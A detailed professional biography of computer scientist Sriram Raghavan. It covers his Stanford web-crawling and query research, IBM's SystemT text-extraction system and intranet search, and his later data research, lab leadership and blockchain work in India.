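# Sriram Raghavan: a professional biography, from Stanford database research to IBM Research AI

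## Who he is, and his web research at Stanford (to 2004)

Sriram Raghavan is a computer scientist who has spent most of his career at IBM. He joined IBM's Almaden Research Center in San Jose, California, in 2004 and moved to its lab in Bangalore about six years later. He ran IBM's research lab in India from 2016 to 2019, according to MITCNC's *Sriram Raghavan*, and then became Vice President for IBM Research AI. IBM's May 2026 profile, *Sriram Raghavan*, lists him as General Manager of IBM Software, India and of its Software Innovation Lab.

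He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras in 1998, according to the institute. It is less clear what degree, if any, he earned at Stanford, and a doctorate is unconfirmed. IBM calls him an "alumnus" of the university but names no degree. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists 40 students of Hector Garcia-Molina, the professor with whom he wrote his Stanford papers, and Raghavan is not among them. His absence proves little, because the list relies on submissions and includes one student twice.

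Searches for his papers also turn up work by other people with his name. The csauthors.net page *Sriram Raghavan* lists at least 48 papers from 1999 to 2025 under a single author, including both an IBM paper on a vision model and work on reconstructing browser sessions for digital forensics. The dblp bibliography, which most computer scientists use, mixes the namesakes too. Co-authors and affiliations are a safer guide. rmarcus.info's *Sriram Raghavan* lists only seven papers and connects the Stanford database work to the later work at IBM.

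### Crawlers and the WebBase repository

A web crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and stores copies of them. *Searching the Web*, a 2001 survey that Raghavan wrote with Arasu, Cho and other colleagues, describes the basic loop. The crawler starts with a queue of addresses. It takes one, downloads the page, extracts the links, adds the new addresses to the queue and repeats. An indexer then records, for every word in the stored pages, the addresses where it occurs. A search engine consults this index when someone types a query.

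The crawling loop is simple, but the size of the web made it hard to carry out. The web had more than a billion pages. When members of the group followed over half a million of them for four months, about 23% changed daily, and in the .com domain 40% did. No crawler could fetch every page, let alone keep its copies current, so it had to choose which pages to fetch first and which to revisit. It also had to limit the load it put on other people's servers, because an annoyed administrator could block it.

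Raghavan worked on these problems in Hector Garcia-Molina's group, which kept its crawled pages in a repository called WebBase. The name predates his involvement. In *What can you do with a Web in your Pocket?*, Brin, Motwani and colleagues (1998) described a Stanford WebBase of roughly 25 million pages, about 150 gigabytes of HTML. They used it to develop PageRank, which gives a page a high score when pages with high scores link to it, and to build an experimental search engine called Google. Garcia-Molina and Terry Winograd directed the digital library project that supported Larry Page and Sergey Brin, according to History of Information's *Google Begins with a Search Engine Called "BackRub"*.

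Raghavan's own contributions to WebBase began with its infrastructure. In *WebBase*, Hirai, Raghavan and colleagues (2000) adapted standard storage and indexing methods to a large shared collection of web pages. In *Building a Distributed Full-Text Index for the Web*, Melnik, Raghavan and colleagues (2001) spread the word index over several machines and substantially cut the time needed to build it by overlapping the stages, so that one batch of pages could load while the processor worked on another.

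WebBase was meant to spare other researchers the job of crawling the web. *Stanford WebBase components and applications* (Cho, Garcia-Molina and colleagues, 2006), which Raghavan wrote with six others, describes the whole system: a crawler, a repository, an indexer, and a service that streamed stored pages to outside users at high speed. Scores of research and teaching organisations used it, mostly to study the structure of the web's links or the language of its pages. After Raghavan left for IBM, the collection also became a historical archive. A grant description at Grantome mentions quarterly copies of all US government websites and daily crawls in 2005 of some 350 sites relevant to Hurricane Katrina.

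### HiWE, a crawler that fills in forms

A crawler that only follows links misses every page that a site produces in response to a search form. These pages are called the hidden web, and they include much of the content of library catalogues, press archives and company databases. Raghavan and Garcia-Molina designed a crawler to reach them, HiWE (the Hidden Web Exposer), and described it in *Crawling the Hidden Web*. They presented the work as a poster in May 2001 and in full at that year's VLDB, a leading database conference. HiWE is task-specific, so it searches for pages on a chosen subject rather than trying to cover the whole hidden web. A person picks the subject and supplies some of the terms that the crawler enters into the forms.

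HiWE first breaks a form into fields, such as selection lists, which offer a fixed set of choices, and text boxes, which accept any text. It then has to find each field's label, the words that tell a visitor what the field is for. Labels can be hard to find because text that appears beside a box on the screen may be far from it in the page's code. The words "Company name", for instance, may be in a different table cell from their box, with nothing in the code to connect the two.

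Raghavan and Garcia-Molina used the page's visual layout to find each field's label. Their method, LITE ("layout-based information extraction"), estimates where the form and the text around it would appear on the screen. For each field, it finds the closest pieces of text horizontally and vertically, ranks them by position, font size and style, and chooses the highest-ranked one as the label. On a test set of 100 forms, LITE was 93% accurate, compared with 72% and 83% for two rival methods.

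HiWE then looks the label up in a table. Each row pairs a label with a set of values, and each value has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the crawler should trust it. A row for "company" might hold one name at weight 1, because the user typed it in, and another at 0.5, because the crawler found it while crawling. The matching is approximate, so small differences in wording do not matter. When a form has a selection list, the form supplies the acceptable values, and HiWE gives each of them weight 1. It also reuses these values on other sites, so a list of companies on one site provides names to type into an empty company box on the next.

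The combinations multiply quickly. Ten document types, 50 companies and 12 months make 6,000 ways to fill in one form, and no site owner would welcome 6,000 requests. HiWE therefore boils the weights in each combination down to a single score, ranks the combinations and submits only those that reach a threshold. Raghavan and Garcia-Molina compared three scoring rules. The minimum rule takes the lowest weight in the combination. The average rule takes the mean. The probabilistic rule treats each weight as the chance that the value is a useful one and computes the chance that at least one of them is:

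score = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − wₙ)

Suppose a form has three fields, the candidate values have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.6. Under the minimum rule, the combination scores 0.5 and fails. Under the average rule, it scores 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 and passes. Under the probabilistic rule, it scores 1 − (0 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 1, the highest possible score.

The weakness of the probabilistic rule is that a single value of weight 1 makes the whole product zero and the score 1, whatever the other fields contain. Every option in a selection list has weight 1, so any form with a selection list passes, even if the crawler has typed near-nonsense into the text box beside it. The average rule has a milder form of the same problem. With two selection lists and one text box, the average cannot fall below 2/3, so every such form passes at a threshold of 0.6. Only the minimum rule would still reject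 these forms when the value in the text box has a low weight.

After submitting a form, HiWE checks whether the returned page contains real results, an error message, or a notice that nothing matched. It stores the page and uses the outcome to help choose later values.

In the main trial, HiWE collected material on the semiconductor industry from 50 sites. It found 218 forms and used 94 of them, partly because it skipped forms with fewer than three fields. A submission counted as a success if it returned at least one search result.

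| Scoring rule | Submissions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3,214 | 2,853 | 88.8% |
| Average | 3,760 | 3,126 | 83.1% |
| Probabilistic | 4,316 | 2,810 | 65.1% |

Choosing between the minimum and average rules is a matter of preference. The average rule made 546 more submissions than the minimum rule and had 273 more successes, or one for every two extra submissions. Someone who wants as many pages as possible might accept that rate. The probabilistic rule was the worst choice here, because it made the most submissions and had the fewest successes.

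That last figure is a little odd, though. The probabilistic score is never lower than the average, and the average is never lower than the minimum, so with the same threshold and table of values, the probabilistic rule should accept everything the other two accept and lose no successes. Most likely the runs ended up with different tables, since HiWE adds to its table as it crawls. A bigger reservation is that the success rate measures only how often the crawler's requests succeeded, not how much of each database it retrieved.

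Raghavan and Garcia-Molina acknowledged two gaps in HiWE. It could not handle dependencies between fields, so if a form asked for a state and a city, it might well pair a city with the wrong state. It also could not leave a field blank, although people often do.

Later hidden-web crawlers mostly dropped the prepared table. In 2005 Alexandros Ntoulas, Petros Zerfos and Junghoo Cho (Cho had co-written the 2001 survey with Raghavan) built a crawler for forms with a single search box, which HiWE skipped. It picked each new search word from the pages it had already downloaded, favouring words likely to bring up many new pages. Google's general search engine had no single subject for which terms could be prepared, so the system described in *Google's Deep Web Crawl* (2008), by Jayant Madhavan, Alon Halevy and colleagues, took its first search words from the site itself and drew more from the results.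 For forms with several fields, it tried small groups of fields, left the rest at their default settings, and kept a group only if changing its values produced clearly different pages. Partly filled forms, which HiWE could not handle, thus became normal practice.

HiWE still seems to be the Stanford paper that other researchers have built on most. It ranks 340th on rmarcus.info, which runs a version of PageRank over research papers. Raghavan's next-highest paper, from his IBM years, ranks 4,054th.

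### Asking questions of a stored web

By 2003, WebBase users could stream pages in bulk or write programs against the indexes. To answer a complicated question, an analyst had to work out by hand which index to read first, which pages to fetch and how to rank the results.

Databases had dealt with this difficulty long before through declarative queries, in which the user specifies the result and the system works out how to get it. Someone who asks a company database for all the engineers in the Chennai office does not specify whether to begin with the list of engineers or the list of offices. The system's query optimizer compares the possible routes, estimates how much computing each would take, and picks one with a low estimate. Raghavan later worked at IBM on SystemT, a text-analysis system that divides the work between user and system in the same way.

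Several people had already designed declarative languages for the web. *Applications of a Web Query Language* argues for them using the example of a search for IBM's catalogue of personal computer prices. The keyword search returned 92 references, including an advertisement for an "I Bought Mac" T-shirt, because keyword searches ignore how pages link to one another. But the languages of the 1990s mostly queried the live web or helped people manage websites, and they had no way to rank results. Raghavan and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *Complex Queries over Web Repositories*, wanted a language with built-in ranking that ran over a stored copy of the web.

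Their leading example is a query to find which universities Stanford's researchers on mobile networking collaborate with, using links as evidence. The query selects every page in the stanford.edu domain that contains the phrase "Mobile networking", and weights it by its PageRank combined with how well its text matches. It then finds the other .edu domains those pages link to, scores each domain by the total weight of the Stanford pages that link to it, and lists the top ten. If two Stanford pages weigh 0.8 and 0.3, and both link to Berkeley but only the heavier one links to MIT, then Berkeley scores 1.1 and MIT 0.8.

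Answering the request means treating the same pages as text to find the phrase, as a graph (a network of points joined by arrows) to follow the links, and as rows in a table to look up a page's domain or PageRank. A text search engine could find the phrase and a relational database could look up the domains, but neither was much use for the whole request.

Raghavan and Garcia-Molina brought the three together by turning everything into tables that refer to pages or links. Every operation in their algebra takes such tables and returns another, so operations can follow one another in any number. The mobile networking query starts with the table of all pages and selects the Stanford ones. It ranks them by text match, ranks them again by PageRank and merges the two rankings. It then follows the links outward with the weights attached, looks up the domain of each page it reaches, adds up the weights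 by domain and keeps ten. (Read literally, these steps count a Stanford page twice if it links to two different Berkeley pages, which the question in its English form does not ask for.)

Weights are not always available. In another of their examples, a newspaper editor wants to use personal home pages to compare the popularity of Dilbert, Doonesbury and Peanuts at Stanford. Nothing reliably marks a page as personal. A tilde or "/people/" in the address is a good hint, but the editor could hardly say whether such a page should get a weight of 0.6 or 0.9. So the algebra also allows preferences without weights, expressed as a partial order in which some pages rank ahead of others by no stated amount and many pairs are left unranked.

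The hard part was defining how the other operations affect preferences. If a query groups pages by language, one group comes ahead of another only if every page in the first comes ahead of every page in the second. If the query keeps just the best k results, it cannot drop a page and keep a less preferred one. Following links needs no special rule, because Raghavan and Garcia-Molina define it as a combination of a join and a grouping, and the rules for those operations determine the resulting preferences. If a user prefers English pages, for example, pages linked only from English pages automatically come ahead of pages linked only from non-English ones.

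A collection of 110 million pages has over a billion links, too many to search quickly, so the optimizer's main task was to avoid reading most of them. It relied on typical queries concerning only a small part of the web. The group sorted pages into clusters with the same domain, similar addresses and similar outgoing links. The system kept a small map of which clusters link to which in memory, and stored the links themselves on disk in chunks. The optimizer judged each plan by how much chunk data it would have to load.

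One example query in the paper looks for German pages that pages with high PageRank link to. Statistics for each cluster show high-ranking pages only in clusters A and B, and German pages only in C, D and E. On the map, A has no links to any of the German clusters, and B has none to E. The system can therefore rule out A and E before reading any links from disk, and load only the chunks for B and for its links to C and D. The optimizer can also run each step backwards, from the German pages to the pages that link to them, and change the order of the steps. For a query with two link-following steps, it compares eight plans. When the user wants only the top few results, the system loads the most promising chunks first and stops once it has enough.

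In a test of nine queries on 35 million pages with about 600 million links, the optimizer cut the running time of most queries by 40 to 45% compared with a deliberately simple plan that took the steps in the order written. A broader test used 30 queries on five collections of 20 million pages each. Compared with keeping the links in an ordinary relational database, the clustered storage alone saved 35 to 40% of the time, and the storage and optimizer together saved 70 to 80%. Raghavan and Garcia-Molina chose the queries themselves. The saving over a relational database is the more informative result, because most people would have used one at the time.

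## Text analytics and enterprise search at IBM Almaden (2004 to 2010)

At Almaden, Raghavan turned from the public web to text inside companies, such as emails, call-centre notes and internal web pages. A database can do little with such text in its raw form. *Managing Information Extraction* (Doan, Ramakrishnan and Vaithyanathan, 2006) gives the example of a car manufacturer that collects service reports from its dealers. Each report has fields for the date, make and dealer, plus a box for comments. To work out how common brake problems are in New York, the manufacturer needs facts from both the fields and the comments. Information extraction supplies the facts in the comments by turning free text into structured records, such as names paired with phone numbers. Companies also wanted to use it to check their compliance with regulations and to remove sensitive details from documents.

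Shivakumar Vaithyanathan led the Almaden group that worked on text analytics and enterprise search, in a project called Avatar. Raghavan co-wrote an early account of Avatar's extraction system with four colleagues (Jayram, Krishnamurthy et al., 2006). The group's best-known product was SystemT, a rule-based extraction system. Accounts differ on whether work on it began in 2005 or 2006.

One early use of extraction was search. The prototype in *Avatar Semantic Search*, shown at the SIGMOD database conference in 2006, extracted facts from documents in advance and stored them in a database. It then turned each keyword query into precise queries over those facts. For example, an ordinary search engine given the query "tom phone" looks for emails containing both words, so it misses one in which Tom gives a number without writing "phone". Avatar could interpret the query as a request for emails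 from Tom that mention a phone number, and it prompted the user to choose the intended meaning. IBM gave nearly the same example in The Register's *IBM gets handle on unstructured data* (2006). The group demonstrated the prototype on a blog collection and on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company.

### Where the older grammars lost matches

This kind of search does not work if the system fails to extract the phone number. Most rule-based extraction systems of the time used cascading grammars, which are sets of patterns applied in fixed phases. One phase might use word lists to label first and last names, and the next might combine those labels into full names. Each phase processes its input from left to right, and that input must be a single sequence of labels that do not overlap.

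*SystemT* (Chiticariu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2010) shows how a grammar in CPSL, the standard grammar language, can misidentify the people in "we will meet Mark Scott, Howard Smith". "Scott" is on the lists of both first and last names, but CPSL allows only one rule to match there, and its tie-breaking rules make "Scott" a first name. The next phase looks for a first name followed by a last name, so it doesn't match "Mark Scott". It reports three people: Mark, Scott and Howard Smith.

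Later grammar languages fixed this mistake by letting several rules match at the same place, but other mistakes remained. In an Enron email with a list of names that begins "Skilling, Cindy", a rule for names written last name first matches these two people as one name. Discarding such a match whenever it overlaps with an ordinary full name that starts later fixes the error, but a grammar that reads from left to right needs custom code to do that.

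These choices can change the results a good deal. In December 2008, Krishnamurthy, Li and colleagues reported in *SystemT* that they had run three rules over 4.5 million blog entries to find musicians mentioned close to their instruments. The rules overlapped on words like "Pipe", which could be an instrument or part of the name John Pipe. The grammar found 6,931 matches when instruments took priority and 5,483 when names did.

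Grammars were also slow, because checking a pattern can require examining every character in a document. When the group ran the same three rules over 480,000 blog entries, pattern matching took more than 90% of the running time.

### How SystemT runs a rule

SystemT works with spans, which are stretches of text identified by their start and end positions, so it does not need a single sequence of labels. Rows of spans make up tables, and every operator takes tables and returns a table, as in the web query algebra Raghavan had worked on at Stanford. Two overlapping spans can both remain until the developer writes a rule that explicitly removes one.

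There are 12 operators. Extract finds spans in the text by looking up words in a dictionary or by using a regular expression, a pattern such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". Select keeps the rows that meet a condition, and join pairs up rows from two tables. Block finds places where matches cluster together. Consolidate deals with overlaps, for instance by discarding any span that lies inside another.

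Developers write the rules in AQL (Annotation Query Language), which resembles the database language SQL. Li, Reiss and Chiticariu (2011), in *SystemT*, used a small example that finds people's phone numbers. One rule extracts first names with a dictionary, and another extracts phone numbers with a regular expression. A third rule joins them. With the tables renamed, it looks like this:

```
create view Contact as
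select CombineSpans(N.name, T.number) as match
from Name N, Telephone T
where FollowsTok(N.name, T.number, 0, 5);
```

The last line requires the number to come after the name, with at most five tokens (roughly, words) between them. In the sentence "Call Anna or Martin on 555-0134", counting characters from zero, Anna is the span from 5 to 9, Martin is 13 to 19, and the number is 23 to 31. Both names are close enough to the number, so the join returns two spans, 5 to 31 and 13 to 31. The second lies inside the first, so consolidation can discard it and leave "Anna or Martin on 555-0134".

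Because the rule does not specify whether to look for names or numbers first, SystemT's optimizer chooses by estimating how much processor time each plan would take on a typical document. Suppose, with invented figures, that a document has 10,000 words and 20 names, and that looking up a word in the dictionary takes 1 unit of time and testing it against the phone pattern takes 5. The obvious plan finds every name and every number and then pairs them, which takes 10,000 + 50,000 = 60,000 units before any pairing. Another plan finds the names and tests only the ten words after each one, which takes 10,000 + (20 × 10 × 5) = 11,000 units and gives the same result. If finding names took longer than finding numbers, the optimizer could start with the numbers and look to the left for names, which a left-to-right grammar cannot do.

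Raghavan's Stanford optimizer was designed to avoid reading from disk, but SystemT spent almost all its time matching patterns and dictionaries. The biggest speed gains came from skipping unnecessary matching. When looking for concert reviews in blogs, for example, SystemT can first check for a mention of a concert and skip the review patterns if there is none. It can also match many dictionaries in a single pass and use faster, specialised programs for simple patterns.

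Chiticariu and colleagues also proved that AQL can express every extraction task that grammars can express without custom code, and some that they cannot, such as counting the review phrases in a passage. They proved too that for a broad class of the machines that run grammars, SystemT has a plan with the same computational complexity. This second theorem guarantees only that SystemT need not be slower, though Li and colleagues later described it as proof that a far more efficient plan generally exists. The evidence that SystemT is faster comes from experiments.

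### The tests against grammar systems

IBM's researchers ran the experiments themselves. For the 2008 paper, they wrote rules to find informal concert reviews and ran them on 4.5 million blog entries, about 5.1 gigabytes. Their own hand-tuned grammar took about seven hours. Translating the rules directly into SystemT's operators halved the time, and the optimizer cut it to under 30 minutes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported an overall speedup of nearly 20 times.

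The 2010 paper compared IBM's system with GATE, a widely used text-processing system, and ANNIE, GATE's ready-made rules for finding names and places. The accuracy test compared how well ANNIE and IBM's own rules found people's names. It used F1, a score that combines precision (the share of reported names that are correct) with recall (the share of real names that the system finds).

| Test collection | ANNIE, exact matches | SystemT, exact matches | ANNIE, partial matches counted | SystemT, partial matches counted |
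|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails about meetings | 52.5 | 85.3 | 70.7 | 89.7 |
| News reports and broadcasts | 34.3 | 92.4 | 68.1 | 94.3 |

The large gap does not show that grammars are that much less accurate, because IBM's team did not tune ANNIE for these collections and acknowledged that tuning could improve it. ANNIE's score on the news collection doubles when partial matches count, which suggests that it often found a name but got its boundaries wrong. SystemT's result on the Enron emails is better evidence of its quality, because it beat the best published score of 77.9. The team cautiously concluded that rules written for SystemT can be at least comparable in quality to those written for a grammar.

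The speed results are stronger. The team ran ANNIE both in its standard form and with a faster rule engine, and the table uses the faster version.

| Documents | Average size | ANNIE, KB per second | SystemT, KB per second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company news web pages | 8.8 KB | 42.8 | 498.9 | 12 times |
| Medium financial filings | 401 KB | 26.3 | 703.5 | 27 times |
| Large financial filings | 1.54 MB | 21.1 | 954.5 | 45 times |

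On emails of various sizes, SystemT was 8 to 24 times faster than GATE. The paper's claim of an "order of magnitude" improvement is therefore about right for short documents but too modest for long ones. SystemT also used less memory, averaging 190 MB on the large filings compared with about 2,700 MB for GATE, because it could discard intermediate results once they were no longer needed. GATE's rules can contain custom code, which makes it hard to determine when a result is no longer needed, so GATE kept most results until it had finished the document.

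The group repeated the concert-review task on a different collection of 1.05 million blogs. The grammar found 280 reviews in 5.6 hours, and SystemT found 323 in 10 minutes. Chiticariu and colleagues did not report how many of the extra 43 were genuine.

By 2008, IBM was using SystemT in products including the email program Lotus Notes and eDiscovery Analyzer. Lotus Notes analysed each message with SystemT when the user opened it. In *SystemT*, Chiticariu, Danilevsky and colleagues (2018) counted more than 10 commercial products that included the system, among them BigInsights, Streams and Watson for Drug Discovery. They also counted more than 40 research publications and, in less than 18 months, over 10,000 enrolments in an online course on SystemT. These figures come from SystemT's developers and do not measure how much customers used it.

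Raghavan's contribution is hard to separate from the rest of the team's. He is fourth of six authors on the 2010 paper and third of six on the December 2008 paper, but both lists are alphabetical. *An Algebraic Approach to Rule-Based Information Extraction* (Reiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2008) introduced the operators and the optimizer's strategies. Its author list is not alphabetical, and he is second of five, which suggests he played a substantial part in the central idea. He is not an author of the 2011 or 2018 overviews, which appeared after he had moved to India.

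### Hand-written rules and machine learning

Many academic researchers preferred systems that learned to extract information from labelled examples. In *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) found that rules still dominated commercial products. When a rule produces a wrong answer, a company can see why and change the rule. Correcting one error in a learned model may mean collecting more examples and retraining, which can alter other answers too.

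The main objection to rules is that writing them takes work. Someone has to anticipate the different ways people express the same fact, and revise the rules when a new kind of document arrives. Raghavan co-authored *Regular Expression Learning for Information Extraction* (Li, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2008), which sought to reduce this work by using machine learning to help produce the patterns. By 2018, SystemT could also call a trained model from within an AQL program, and learning algorithms could generate human-readable AQL rules.

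A developer can now ask a large language model in plain English for every person and phone number in an email, without writing rules or labelling examples. The model can usually handle a sentence like "Anna has moved desks again, so the number to try from Monday is 555-0134", where the name and number are too far apart for the AQL rule above. For varied, informal text, it now makes little sense to start by writing hundreds of rules by hand.

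Rules still suit very large collections, fixed formats and cases where an auditor needs to trace every answer. A language model uses far more computing per document than a pattern match does, and it may return a phone number that is not in the text. A span in SystemT always points to actual characters in the document, although the rule may have picked the wrong ones. Language models can also write rules, which then run over millions of documents with little computing, so the labour of writing rules is less of an objection than it was.

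### Finding the right page on IBM's intranet

Raghavan also worked on enterprise search, which covers an organisation's own documents and internal websites. IBM's search engine was bad at finding the particular pages employees often wanted, such as a department's home page. The usual query for the Global Technology Services home page was "gts", but standard web-search methods did not put the page in the top 50 results. Raghavan was the third of four authors on *Navigating the Intranet with High Precision* (Zhu, Löser and colleagues, 2007), which addressed this problem.

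Acronyms were a large part of the problem, making up 32 of the 60 most frequent queries. Slides by Zhu and colleagues put "idp" at the top of the list, with more than 160,000 searches. It had 11 meanings at IBM, and people most often wanted "Individual Development Plan".

The group's system identified likely destinations before anyone searched. It first looked for clues, such as the words "home page", in each page's title, address and navigation links. This produced too many candidates, because people often put a phrase like "Howard Ho home page" at the top of every page on their site. So the system grouped related pages and used their addresses to find the main one in each group. It kept about 55,000 of the 5.5 million pages.

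It then listed the ways someone might search for each page. For pages about people, it generated variants of their names. For other pages, it used a dictionary of about 27,000 acronyms and their expansions, compiled from the intranet, so "gts" now led to Global Technology Services. These terms went into a separate index that excluded the rest of the page's text.

The team tested the system on frequent queries from the summer of 2006, for which experts had identified the correct pages. The new system ranked the correct page first for 26.8% of queries, compared with 14.0% for IBM's existing search, and in the top five for 46.4%, compared with 22.7%. These figures leave out 25 of the 346 test queries because the new system returned nothing for them. Counting those as failures lowers its top-five rate to 43.1%.

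Some of the remaining errors were pages meant for another country. IBM had about a dozen home pages for "ip telephony", one for each country with the service, and the Japanese page was of little use to an employee in Italy. Filtering results by the employee's country improved the ranking scores for every country tested except the United States, where it was hard to tell American pages from global ones. The comparison is rough because each country's score covers a different set of queries.

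### Search databases and rewrite rules

Avatar and the intranet system both had to interpret short keyword queries. Raghavan, Vaithyanathan and Yunyao Li worked with two other Almaden researchers, Ronald Fagin and Benny Kimelfeld, to give this interpretation a more rigorous mathematical basis. Their model, called a search database system, combines a collection of documents with a database of the people, phone numbers and other things mentioned in those documents.

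*Database Principles in Text Analytics* (Kimelfeld, 2016) explained the model with the email query "from sara john number". The query might mean emails from Sara that mention John and contain a phone number, or emails from Sara that contain John's phone number. Any email that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second is more specific. Specificity matters for ranking because the more specific interpretation is often closer to what the person wanted. *Understanding Queries in a Search Database System* (Fagin, Kimelfeld and colleagues, 2010) defined "more specific" precisely and gave efficient methods for generating and comparing interpretations.

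The words in a query often do not match the database directly, so the system has to rewrite them. Kimelfeld used the query "laura haas email" as an example. One rule recognises "laura haas" as a person. Another rewrites a person followed by "email" as a request for a record linking that person to an email address. A third can search BluePages, IBM's employee directory, for a page with her name in the title.

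The order matters here because the email rule cannot apply until the system has recognised Laura Haas as a person. A simple system applies each rule once in a fixed order, and may miss an interpretation if the order is wrong. *Rewrite rules for search database systems* (Fagin, Kimelfeld and colleagues, 2011) studies the more thorough method of applying the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. This process may never end. For instance, a rule that replaces "email" with "email address" can apply to its own result and keep adding "address".

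No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary set of rewrite rules will stop, so the group found a restriction that guarantees they will stop and that a computer can check efficiently. Raghavan's address changed from Almaden on the 2010 paper to IBM India on the 2011 paper.

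## Research and leadership in India (2010 to 2019)

After six years at Almaden, Raghavan moved to IBM's lab in Bangalore, where he came to lead the Information and Analytics department. The department worked on large-scale data management, text analytics and distributed systems, according to IIT Madras' *Shri. Sriram Raghavan*. His papers from these years deal more with changing or incomplete data than with analyzing text, which was SystemT's purpose.

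### Rerunning only what has changed

The search engine on IBM's intranet depended on a long chain of analyses over millions of pages. By the early 2010s many companies ran such analyses on Hadoop, open-source software that splits a job among many machines. A Hadoop job normally processes the whole collection, which is wasteful when only a few pages have changed since the day before. *SASH* (Sethi, Sachindran and Raghavan, 2013) describes a data store designed for analyses that run continuously and need to process only the changes.

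If, for example, 50,000 of 5.5 million pages change overnight, analysing just those pages means reading less than 1% of the collection. But every later program in the chain also needs a record of what changed and a stable copy to work from while new pages arrive. SASH therefore handles sets of changes, updates single items, and provides snapshots, which preserve the data as it stood at a given moment.

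Sethi and colleagues tried SASH on the workload behind IBM's intranet and extranet search and reported that reading and writing data became "orders of magnitude" faster, which literally means at least 100 times. The analysis as a whole probably sped up by less, because the reported gain covers only reading and writing.

### Working out where a taxi went

Many taxis and phones record their position only every few minutes to save power, so the route between two readings is unknown. In *Inferring Uncertain Trajectories from Partial Observations*, Banerjee, Ranu and Raghavan (2016) tried to reconstruct that route. They first presented their method, InferTra, at a data-mining conference in 2014.

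InferTra gives every road a probability, whereas HRIS, the leading earlier system, predicted a single most likely route. Suppose a taxi could have taken any of three routes, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, and only the second and third cross a particular bridge. The first route is the most likely, but there is a 60% chance that the taxi crossed the bridge.

InferTra uses a database of complete past journeys to learn how often drivers took each road out of a junction, given the time of day and the last few junctions they had passed. Three previous junctions turned out to be enough. It can't rely on finding a past journey that passes through all the recorded points, because there may not be one.

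It then simulates many drives from one recorded point to the next. At each junction the simulated driver picks a road at random, in proportion to those frequencies, and never returns to a place already visited. Some drives head off in the wrong direction, so InferTra abandons the slow ones. If the two readings are X minutes apart and a drive has lasted t minutes, the chance of abandoning it at each step is zero until t passes X. After that it is:

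chance = 1 − e^(−(t − X)/X)

With readings 15 minutes apart, the chance is 28% after 20 minutes and 63% after 30. InferTra keeps only the drives that reach the second point and calculates a road's probability as the share of those drives that used it.

The team tested InferTra on about 137,000 taxi journeys in Beijing, deleting points from some of them and trying to recover the roads taken. Taxis are a hard case because they have no regular routes. With readings 25 minutes apart, InferTra had an F-score of 0.51 (a perfect score is 1), compared with 0.32 for HRIS. It was also up to 20 times faster, because it did not have to search the journey database for each new request. Most of its gain on gaps longer than ten minutes came from keeping alternative routes, since accuracy fell to about the level of HRIS when the team reduced InferTra's answer to the single most likely route.

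InferTra could also estimate where a taxi was at a given moment to within a kilometre, while the error for HRIS reached 3.5 kilometres. The comparison is a bit unfair because HRIS was not designed for this task. Banerjee and colleagues suggested that investigators could use such estimates to find suspects who had been near a bomb blast. But a kilometre of a crowded city holds thousands of people, so such an estimate might narrow a search without placing anyone at the scene.

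### Which phone masts to upgrade

People's routes also matter to mobile phone companies deciding which base stations to upgrade, since they can't afford to upgrade them all. Mitra, Ranu and colleagues (2015) began *Trajectory Aware Macro-cell Planning for Mobile Users* by measuring connection speeds with an Android app over 64 hours of driving. Of the 83 base stations with enough readings, about half were too slow for a medium-quality YouTube video.

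Upgrading the busiest base stations may do little for a commuter whose phone then connects to a slow one. Raghavan and his co-authors therefore counted how many whole journeys each set of upgrades would fix. For example, a commuter might spend 50% of a journey connected to good stations, 30% on slow station A and 20% on slow station B. Upgrading A is enough for video, which can cope with a poor connection for about a fifth of the time, but a phone call needs both upgrades.

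No known method quickly finds the best set of stations to upgrade in a large network, so the team designed approximate methods. In calculations on real and simulated data, with a budget to upgrade 20% of the stations, these methods improved service on three to eight times as many journeys as a method that chose stations by location. The team did not upgrade a working network.

Raghavan is the last author on all three papers. Computer scientists often list the senior member of a team last, which fits his job as head of a department, but his share of the work is unclear.

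### Three jobs at once

Raghavan became director of IBM Research India in January 2016 and also took charge of the Singapore centre in November 2017, according to a copy of his résumé on Stackforce. He set the Indian lab's technical agenda and carried it out with IBM's other labs and business units. He told Quartz in *How IBM Research India went from a back office to using blockchain* that the lab had opened in 1998 to support IBM's service centres and had then moved into analysing data for telecom companies. By the time of the interview, it worked mainly on AI and blockchain.

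In July 2016, IBM announced a Center for Blockchain Innovation in Singapore, where its researchers would work with government agencies on blockchain, cyber-security and AI, according to Asian Scientist's *IBM To Establish Blockchain Innovation Hub In Singapore* (2016).

In his third post, as Chief Technology Officer for IBM in India and South Asia, Raghavan mainly explained IBM's technical plans to clients, developers, start-ups, analysts and the press. When he left, The Times of India reported that his successor had taken over as CTO, but also that Subram Natarajan "continues to be overall CTO" for the same region, so Raghavan's title may have covered only research.

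IBM credits him with making the lab "a global center of expertise in enterprise AI and blockchain" and with "numerous transformative engagements" with clients, but it gave no measurements to support these descriptions of its own executive. The Times of India reported that inventors in India received over 800 of IBM's 9,100 patents in 2018, the second most of any country. That figure covers IBM's inventors across India, not just those in Raghavan's lab.

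### The blockchain years

Raghavan also led IBM Research's blockchain work worldwide. A business blockchain is a record of transactions shared by several approved organisations, each with its own copy. Their computers must agree on a new entry before it is added, and no member can secretly change an old one, so the organisations do not have to reconcile separate books.

One client was the Mahindra Group, an Indian conglomerate that makes vehicles and lends money. A small parts supplier may wait months for payment, and a lender will advance the money only if it trusts the invoice. In November 2016 Mahindra and IBM announced a ledger that would show everyone in such a deal the same record, according to TelecomTV's *Mahindra and IBM to develop blockchain solution for supply chain finance* (2016). Each party would update only its own part of the process, according to IBEF's article of the same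 title. CoinDesk called the ledger a prototype, and it is unclear whether it went into regular use. When FactorDaily asked about blockchain in India, Raghavan mentioned work for Mahindra's finance company, but he described it as a logistics project.

He also said that IBM had helped the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, with its first white paper on blockchain. He told Quartz "we actually helped them write" it, but told FactorDaily that IBM was one of several companies that helped.

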